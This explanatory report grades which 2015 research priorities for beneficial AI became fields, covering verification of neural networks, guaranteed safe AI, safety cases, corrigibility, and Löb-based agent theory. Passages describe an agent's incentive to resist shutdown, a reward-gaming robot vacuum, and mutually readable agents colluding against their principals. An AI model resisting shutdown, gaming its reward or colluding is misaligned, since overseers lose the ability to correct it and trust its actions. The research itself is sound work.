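# Which 2015 research priorities for beneficial AI became active fields

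## What the 2015 list asked for, and how to score it

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) is a twelve-page list of research topics meant to help keep artificial intelligence (AI) reliable and good for society. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, drafted it with Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. It came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with Tegmark as its president, organised the meeting, which had 79 participants over three days, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

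The drafters observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They argued that, now that these techniques were becoming valuable, researchers should also study how to make the results beneficial. They summarized the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), made the same case in a few paragraphs and attached the list as a set of examples. The signatories included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and three leading figures in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's annual report gives 8,600 signatures, and the letter's web page now shows 11,251. A signature is weak evidence of support for any single item, because the signatories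 recommended "expanded research" in general and didn't need a view on specific topics such as Gödel's theorem.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not rank its topics, despite the word "priorities" in its title. It warns repeatedly that its examples are not exhaustive, and it does not forecast which topics would grow. Checking the list against later events therefore shows which questions became fields, but it is little evidence of how much foresight the three people who wrote it had in 2015.

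### The machine learning involved

Understanding several items on the list requires some knowledge of machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Deep learning uses many layers, so that later layers build on features that earlier ones have learned to detect. The resulting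 network can be very capable, but it contains no written rules that a person could read and check, which makes it hard to prove things about it.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and after each one receives a number called the reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The 2015 list called for research on how heavy discounting affects an agent's incentive to gather resources, presumably because an agent with a small γ gains little from hoarding them for the distant future.

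The reward a designer picks may be a poor stand-in for what the designer wants. Russell's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will endlessly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. It would be more sensible to reward the robot for keeping the floor clean.

### The structure of the list

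The short-term half starts with economics: forecasting which jobs will be automated and when, disruption in markets such as finance and insurance, policies for handling the adverse effects, and better economic measures than GDP per capita. The law and ethics section covers liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional ethics of computer scientists. It also asks which AI policies deserve study and what criteria to judge them by. Computer science comes last, under four headings. The long-term half repeats those headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

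| Heading | The drafters' question | Short-term topics | Long-term topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proofs about operating systems, about designs made of separate components, and about learning agents | Proofs about systems that modify themselves; a theory linking specifications to physical machines |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Errors in the specification; computer models of ethical reasoning | How learned concepts carry over to new contexts; foundations of decision-making; learning values |
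| Security | How to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties | Removing exploitable flaws; machine learning against intruders and malware; trust between networked systems | "Containers" for systems that might misbehave; defence against attack from within |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handover between driver and automated vehicle; sharing tasks between people and computers | Systems that do not resist shutdown; resource-seeking; a possible "intelligence explosion" |

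Much of the argument depends on the difference between the first two headings, verification and validity. In the 2015 list, a verification theorem has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Validity covers the two ways a system with a flawless proof can still do harm. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the requirement ψ may be the wrong one, as with the vacuum cleaner. More proof can't fix the second fault, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

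Research on control starts from the claim that an agent that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task afterwards. The drafters called a system without this tendency corrigible, a term from a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The drafters thought work on such systems looked tractable.

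The drafters gave a separate justification for the long-term half as a whole. Few researchers, they wrote, would confidently call the chance of such powerful systems negligible, given precedents like Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They argued that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a small risk of fire is enough to justify home insurance. This argument supports spending something on the long-term items but doesn't help in choosing among them. The drafters offered no way to choose beyond an occasional remark that a topic looked tractable or neglected.

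### Three texts

People who cite "the 2015 research priorities" may mean any of three texts, which share whole pages word for word.

The first is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015" and has 95 references. The Oxford Martin School gives the same date in its listing, Dewey (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Some version existed at least a week earlier, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped to organise the conference, mentioned a research priorities paper in a notice of 15 January, CSER (2015).

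The second is Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an article in *AI Magazine* that the journal dates to 31 December 2015. The copy that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reposted online has 85 references and raises the signature count from "nearly 7000" to over 8,000. Most differences from the January version are small. The article omits a suggestion about Bayesian quadrature (a statistical way of estimating integrals) and another about semantic networks for machine ethics, and it adds a closing reply to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

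Two of the edits changed the meaning. In January the drafters had asked how to fit autonomous weapons into a chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed"; in the magazine, responsibility was to "remain associated with specific human actors". For inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behavior, the drafters first assumed that the observed actor was itself a reinforcement learner. In the magazine they required only a "rational or nearly rational actor", which fits people better. No heading or numbered item was removed, so the two versions can count as one list, the priorities document.

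The third text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, is a companion to the priorities document and more than twice as long. People at the Future of Life Institute compiled it by taking over most of that document and adding questions, many from MIRI's technical agenda. The institute's web page for the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2016) is dated 25 January 2016, which is almost certainly the date of a re-posting. *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016), a page on the same site with the same date, gives 22 January 2015 as the release date of the institute's call for grant proposals. The call itself, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is dated 6 December 2015, yet it sets a first deadline of 1 March 2015 and describes Musk's $10 million as "announced this month".

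That call refers applicants to the survey as the "most comprehensive list" of example questions. The survey's compilers addressed "potential grantees" and thanked the three drafters for the priorities document, so some draft of it already existed. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the grants, recalled that a document expanding on research priorities came out alongside the call, but it could have meant either text. The survey most likely dates from late January 2015, though its compilers promised updated versions and may have edited it later.

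The date matters less than the contents, because readers easily credit the priorities document with items that stand only in the survey.

| Topic | January text | Magazine text | Companion survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, reworded | Yes, in the January wording |
| Corrigible systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Containment | One paragraph | One paragraph | Separate parts on software, psychology, hardware and tripwires |
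| Ontological crisis | Not by name | Not by name | Named, with an example |
| Adversarial examples | No | No | One line on "discontinuity/instability" in deep learning |
| Reading a system's beliefs and goals from outside | No | No | Yes |
| Forecasting AI progress | In passing | In passing | A chapter |

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to something in its picture of the world and a better picture turns out not to contain it. The survey's example is an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds no souls in it. Neither version of the priorities document uses the term or poses the problem. The closest passage is a clause on how agents "embedded in their environments should reason", which cites a 2014 MIRI report by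 Soares. The survey cites the same report for ontological crises, so a reader who followed the reference would have reached the problem.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a learned system get them wrong. For example, a network may label a picture of a bus as an ostrich after changes too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in 2013, more than a year before the conference. Neither version of the priorities document mentions the effect or cites the paper. The survey cites it, as reference 121, in a single line proposing to analyse how such instability could affect deep reinforcement learning. That line appears in the section on control, in a list about agent architectures. It concerns agents that behave erratically and does not mention attackers.

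The drafters' general definition of security would still cover the subject, since altering an input to fool a classifier is intentional manipulation. The survey's one-line question for security, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", fits less well because an attacker who holds a doctored picture up to a camera needs no access to the system. It seems fair to credit the priorities document with the broad question and the survey with pointing to the phenomenon. Items that appear only in the survey also lack whatever weight the letter's signatures carry, because the document attached to the letter was the priorities document.

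### Tests and grades

Four tests set a stricter standard for saying that a topic "took off," because an enthusiast can usually find a few papers to support that claim.

- Independent work: people other than the three drafters and their own research groups publish on the question. Having signed the letter does not count as a connection, or else Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and DeepMind's founders would disqualify a large part of AI research.
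- A shared benchmark or venue: groups can compare results on a common dataset, test or competition, or they meet at a regular workshop or conference.
- Dedicated funding: a grant programme pays for the topic by name, or a company or government keeps a team for it. The grants of 2015 are not enough by themselves, since the institute that promoted the list also ran them.
- Use in practice: someone outside research relies on the results, for instance a developer training a product, a court, or a ministry planning for unemployment.

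An item has a field if it passes the first test and at least two of the others. It is *active* if that field works on the item as the drafters posed it, and *changed* if researchers pursue the question by another method. It is *small* if a few groups still work on it but it doesn't meet the threshold, and *stalled* if little work continues. The threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would lower some borderline items by a grade.

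These grades measure activity, not success. An active field may not have solved its problem, and work on an item may stall because someone proved that the obvious approach cannot work.

Each item gets two grades, one for about 2020 to 2023 and one for 2026. Much of the money and attention in AI moved to language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, during the first period. An item could easily look active before that shift and neglected after it, or the reverse.

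The long-term validity item on values is an example. The drafters doubted that anyone could write down human preferences for a powerful system acting across many domains, and they wanted systems able to "learn or acquire values at run-time". Inverse reinforcement learning was their leading candidate. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, none of them drafters, published a different approach for deep learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person picks the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a second network learns to predict such choices. Its predictions serve as the agent's reward. One of the researchers, Paul Christiano, had signed the letter and led one of the projects in the 2015 grants, according to Open Philanthropy, but that does not disqualify the work under the first test.

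By 2023 the item easily passed the other three tests as well. Companies employed staff to work on it, Anthropic had released a public dataset of human comparisons, and OpenAI had used the method to train ChatGPT. The item has a field, and its grade for 2020 to 2023 is *changed* because choices that people make on request had largely replaced behaviour that a system observes.

There is a case for grading this priority *active*. The January text mentioned "preference learning" in a parenthesis, as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, and cited a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on learning from pairwise comparisons. The magazine version kept the citation but dropped the phrase. If the parenthesis is given full weight, one can argue that RLHF was on the list from the start. But the drafters mentioned preference learning only in that parenthesis, and the method they described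 was inverse reinforcement learning. In 2026 developers still train language models on human comparisons, now alongside judgements from other models, so the second grade is also *changed*.

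## Proofs about programs and neural networks

Of the research areas on the 2015 list, verification had the most finished work to cite. The list's leading example was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine can access. Its developers had proved mathematically that the code meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The list also cited HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied similar methods to vehicle software. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams produced flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers failed to break, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026).

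"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposed extending these examples to AI. An AI system could run on verified software, and engineers could also verify the system's own design if they built it from separate modules for predicting, estimating the state of the world, holding the goals, and choosing actions. They could then combine the guarantees about each module into a guarantee about the whole. The paper acknowledged that nobody had the formal "algebra" to define and compare such designs. Learning made the problem even harder, because the known statistical guarantees needed impractically large samples.

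Deep learning mostly moved away from modular designs. A typical network learns to perceive, predict and choose all at once in a single set of weights, so it has few separate modules to prove guarantees about. Proofs had to be about the weights themselves, a problem on which the drafters could cite only three earlier works.

### Bounding what a network can do

To verify a trained network, a researcher specifies a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, then proves that the property holds for every input in the set. The set might be all pictures that differ from a given photograph of a bus by at most one brightness step per pixel, and the property might be that "bus" gets the highest score. The proof must cover every such picture, whereas testing can check only some of them.

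A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units that use the most common nonlinear function, ReLU. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. This is true, since y is just the absolute value of x.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the sum is at most 1. The method doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same x and so can't both be large at once.

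An exact method recovers this fact by splitting the problem into cases. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. In each case the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. But each unit that could be either on or off within the region doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

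*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, did more than any other paper to start the field of neural network verification. They tested their method on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers wanted the networks to replace a lookup table that took up gigabytes of memory. One property they checked was that a network never gives the best score to "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

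Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It first lets the input and output of each ReLU disagree, then repairs the units whose values don't match, and splits a unit into cases only when repairs keep failing. Most units never need splitting. Katz and colleagues proved several of the properties this way, and for others Reluplex found specific encounters in which a network broke the requirement. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid exponential growth in running time on the worst cases.

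Later verifiers postpone the splitting by using better bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So in the small network, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. Bound-propagation verifiers carry lines like these from layer to layer. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves accumulate, so the verifier still has to split cases, but it can discard a whole group of them once the bounds prove the property for that group.

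### The contest and the size of the networks

Since 2020 the builders of these tools have competed every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems and eight teams, one of which withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development is led from the University of Illinois. It combines bound propagation with branching and tunes its bounding lines automatically.

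| Problem set in 2025 | Task | Weights | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a small drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Labelling small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Labelling pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Labelling photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's units fixed, while others let every pixel vary. The architecture also matters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are much harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team therefore made the contest's transformers unusually shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test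 pictures correctly. In the results of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool proved the property in under two seconds on many of these transformer problems for which no other entrant recorded a time. The best tool evidently handles toy transformers like these easily.

Language models are several thousand times larger than any network in the contest. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, openly released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than ten million times as many as the contest's transformers. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem despite recent efforts.

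There is one way around the size problem, at least for a narrow property. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing* (2019) how to guarantee that small changes to a picture cannot change its label, without looking inside the network at all. Their method adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and outputs the most frequent label. A small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the label is safe against any change of total size below

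R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R comes to about 0.5.

The method only needs to run the network, so it works on large ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the photographs in a standard test as both correctly labelled and safe up to a radius of 0.5. That radius is small. An attacker who spread the change evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a typical input picture could move each value by only about a third of one brightness step. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the verifier estimates p from samples, and it applies to the majority vote, which takes thousands of runs per picture. Still, the result shows that researchers can prove something useful about a network too large to analyse, if they accept a weak property and a statistical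 guarantee.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even an unlimited verifier could check a language model only against a formally stated property. Engineers could write the collision requirement as inequalities over five numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "does not help anyone build a weapon", because whether a text helps depends on what happens after someone reads it.

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, tried to avoid both problems in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system's behaviour satisfies the specification in the world model. The world model supplies the assumption φ in the 2015 theorem, and the specification supplies the requirement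 ψ.

The size of the AI system then matters much less. If a large model can be made to produce a smaller object, such as a control program for a power grid, along with a proof that the object is safe, nobody has to prove anything about the model's weights. A simple program checks the proof, and the object is used only if the proof is valid. The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, set out to build such a "gatekeeper". Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

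An obvious objection is that the proof holds only in the model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that people cannot obtain guarantees about the physical world this way, because they lack detailed enough models of it and complete enough data about its present state. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require a mathematical model of human biology that no one has. The 2015 list had already acknowledged a similar problem with ψ, since it is impossible to verify a specification.

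Defenders of the approach reply that a world model doesn't need to be complete if it errs on the side of caution. Where the modellers are unsure what will happen, they can include every possibility and require the proof to cover all of them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds several measures. The specification can set a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so that nobody has to define a good outcome in full. A monitor can check during operation whether observations still fit the model, and a simpler backup controller can take over when they don't. Engineers would certify the controller, monitor and backup together, much as the drafters had imagined for modular agents.

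This is a good answer for a power grid, where engineers have models they trust with people's lives, but a much weaker one for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A world model broad enough to cover everything those people might do would also include disaster as a possible result of almost any output, so the gatekeeper would have to reject nearly everything. The interval method fails in the same way when it returns an upper bound of 2 for a quantity that never exceeds 1. Tighter models would fix this, but nobody has them for human behaviour.

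ARIA has since moved towards the cases where the answer is good. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand meant to develop AI with the skills that the gatekeeper scheme needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of those skills. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised plan that ARIA also changed direction because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple remains an adviser.

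The programme remains large, at £59 million, and runs to the end of 2027. Its theory strand includes 22 projects, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. Its applications work has turned to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that target everything from software containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices, according to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA is still funding a version of what was hoped for in 2015, but mainly the part about ordinary software.

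### Proofs written by machines

Ordinary software has well-defined behaviour, which makes it much easier to specify than the world. The obstacle to verification was labour. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals that launched the cybersecurity work.

Language models could greatly reduce the work of writing these proofs, and their unreliability matters less here than in almost any other use. A small, trusted program checks each step of a finished proof, so a proof that passes can be trusted whether a mathematician or an error-prone model wrote it. If the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

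In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which usually requires more of the proof to be written out. The number of tasks differed between languages, so the gaps are only a rough measure of relative difficulty. On the narrower task of proving Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

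Benchmark problems are usually much smaller than working systems, but researchers have since proved a property of at least one real program. Ammann reports that a team at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to port zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

That theorem also shows how much still depends on the specification. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it too. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a damaged file that no compressor produced, which is a common way to attack such software. Engineers can state and prove these further properties, but only if they think of them. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining risk lies in properties that people forgot to specify.

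ARIA accepts this in its call and requires the funded teams to work in eight-week cycles to deal with it. They build and verify a component for six weeks. An independent red team with access to all the work then spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week learning from the result. The call also excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks that remain after such exclusions account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even complete success would therefore leave most of the computer security problem unsolved, though solving the rest would be very valuable.

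Almost all this work concerns software around AI systems or software written by them. It strengthens the verified foundation that the drafters wanted AI systems to run on, but it does not establish what a language model running on that foundation will do.

### Safety cases as a substitute

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still make a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used the method long before AI developers took an interest. Its author divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence that a reviewer can challenge. That evidence can be a formal proof, a test result or an expert's judgement.

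In *Safety cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described what such arguments might look like for advanced AI. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. When that stops being credible, a developer might argue that controls outside the model would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. Each argument needs different evidence, and all of it is weaker than a proof. Testers may fail to make a model do something dangerous only because they didn't try hard enough, whereas a sound verifier's proof covers every input in the specified region.

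OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which, as its title indicates, focuses on training rather than deployment. In August, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that strengthening safeguards throughout training had become more urgent. It cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that OpenAI's next model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity.

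Unlike proofs, safety cases are already feasible for models with a trillion weights. The danger is that the developer usually writes the case for its own product and chooses the evidence. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". This report treats safety cases as related to verification rather than part of it, because the 2015 drafters asked for proofs of formal properties.

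### Grade

Verification of programs and learned systems was *active* in 2020–2023 and still is in 2026. Many groups with no connection to the drafters work on it and share a test in VNN-COMP. Public agencies have funded it explicitly, including DARPA through its Assured Autonomy programme and now ARIA. *Active* fits better than *changed* because the drafters defined verification broadly enough to include examining networks after training, which is what most researchers do, and the earlier work they cited was of the same kind. There is still a case for *changed*, because the drafters wanted confidence that an agent would *learn* to meet its design criteria.

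Two of the drafters' more ambitious requests would get a lower grade. Designing whole agents from verified modules is *small* in both periods, although ARIA's plan still draws on the idea in its monitors and backup controllers. The general theory linking specifications to physical machines is also *small* in both. Work on it has more money and more teams than in 2023, but still seems to lack a common benchmark and has few if any users outside research.

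## Theory of ideal agents: self-trust, decision theory and ontological crises

Several long-term items on the 2015 list concerned agents that rewrite themselves, reason about other agents, or revise their whole picture of the world. Nobody had built such agents, so researchers could study them only as mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda, defended this approach with the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of moves and replies. Nobody can run that search, but it explains why practical chess programs work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

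Bill Hibbard, who gave the drafters feedback, objected to part of this programme in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that agents that act only on logical proof might be provably well behaved, but that AI's recent successes had come from abandoning logic for statistical learning.

### Why a machine cannot simply trust its own proofs

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* warned that a powerful formal system cannot be used "in the obvious way" to show that similar systems are reliable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple case. A machine M may take some action only after it has established a sentence A, using a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic. M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can now conclude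 that S proves A, but to act it must establish A itself, which requires the step "if S proves A, then A", written □A → A.

By Löb's theorem, from 1955, S can prove □A → A only if S can prove A. To see why, suppose S proves □A → A, and add to S the assumption that A is false. The enlarged system then proves that S does not prove A. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give S a proof of A. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so S proves A.

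M has to fetch the assistant's proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows what the result will be. An AI that designs a smarter successor is in a worse position, because it would have to check in advance every proof the successor might act on. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

One way round it is to give each successor a weaker formal system, which the stronger one can prove sound, but eventually there is no weaker system left to hand down. Weaver considers letting M act on "S proves A" as well as on A. This works for the assistant but not for general statements. For example, S can prove that, for every number n, it has a proof of "n does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". But it can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, since that would establish its own consistency.

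Weaver's own solution adds a predicate, "assertible", to the system. From A, the system may infer that A is assertible, but no axiom lets it infer A from the assertibility of A. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also showed that it never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, provided the original axioms are true. An agent could therefore safely act on what the system proves assertible, though people have to establish from outside the system that this is safe.

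The problem extends beyond MIRI's hypothetical agents. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists routinely use, become inconsistent once they contain sentences about themselves. The paper proposes two replacements.

Most recent work avoids the obstacle by giving up certainty. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, studied programs that estimate quantities from incomplete arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such a program from trusting its own estimates, because the program can revise them later, though this is plausible rather than proven. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-improving language models and requires only approximate trust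 in a successor over a limited period.

### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use in work on *program equilibrium*, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. The drafters cited this work and wanted agents to take account of correlations between their own behaviour and that of others. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But the programs won't cooperate if their texts differ by even one space.

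A more robust program searches all proofs up to length k for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls it DupocBot. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. To see why, let φ be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If φ has a short enough proof, the search will find it and the program will cooperate, so φ will be true. The proof system can therefore prove □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ has such a proof, and by Löb's theorem it can also prove φ. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem that applies to searches of limited length.

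By the same argument, which uses Löb's theorem, a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof of defection will defect against its own copy, even though its rule sounds friendlier. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that nearly all of this design space is unexplored. It also warns that agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for.

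Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would physically bring about. A causal agent therefore defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, because its choice can't physically affect the copy's choice, even though the two must choose alike. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a theory that accounts for this logical link, and pointed out that the link is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a program still counts as a copy if someone has rewritten it in another language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

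Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that gives the best results, given that its copies and people predicting it also compute that function. The philosopher Will MacAskill replied in 2019 with a case in which an agent must choose between a left box that contains a bomb and a right box that is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right box, and she left a note saying so. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, since an agent whose function outputs "left" almost never finds a bomb in it. MacAskill thought this recommendation was plainly wrong because the agent can see the bomb before choosing.

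Defenders answer that agents who follow the theory save $100 in practically every such case and burn in almost none. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a rule by its advice to someone already in the situation or by how its followers fare overall, and I don't think more examples will settle it. MacAskill and another critic, Wolfgang Schwarz, also raised a more technical objection that seems harder to answer. Applying the theory requires knowing what would follow if a function had an output it does not actually have, and nobody has a good account of such impossible suppositions.

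A related proposal, updateless decision theory, brought this work back to self-trust. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads she asks you for $10. On tails she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. An updateless agent pays, because after seeing observation o it picks the action a that maximizes

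E(utility | my response to o is a),

where the expectation uses its beliefs from before it saw anything.

Such an agent already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to, so it should have little reason to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves versions of this claim. In the most interesting version, the agent doesn't know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same rule. Under strong assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Each modification may change only one response, and the agent must estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. The paper describes its results as sketches.

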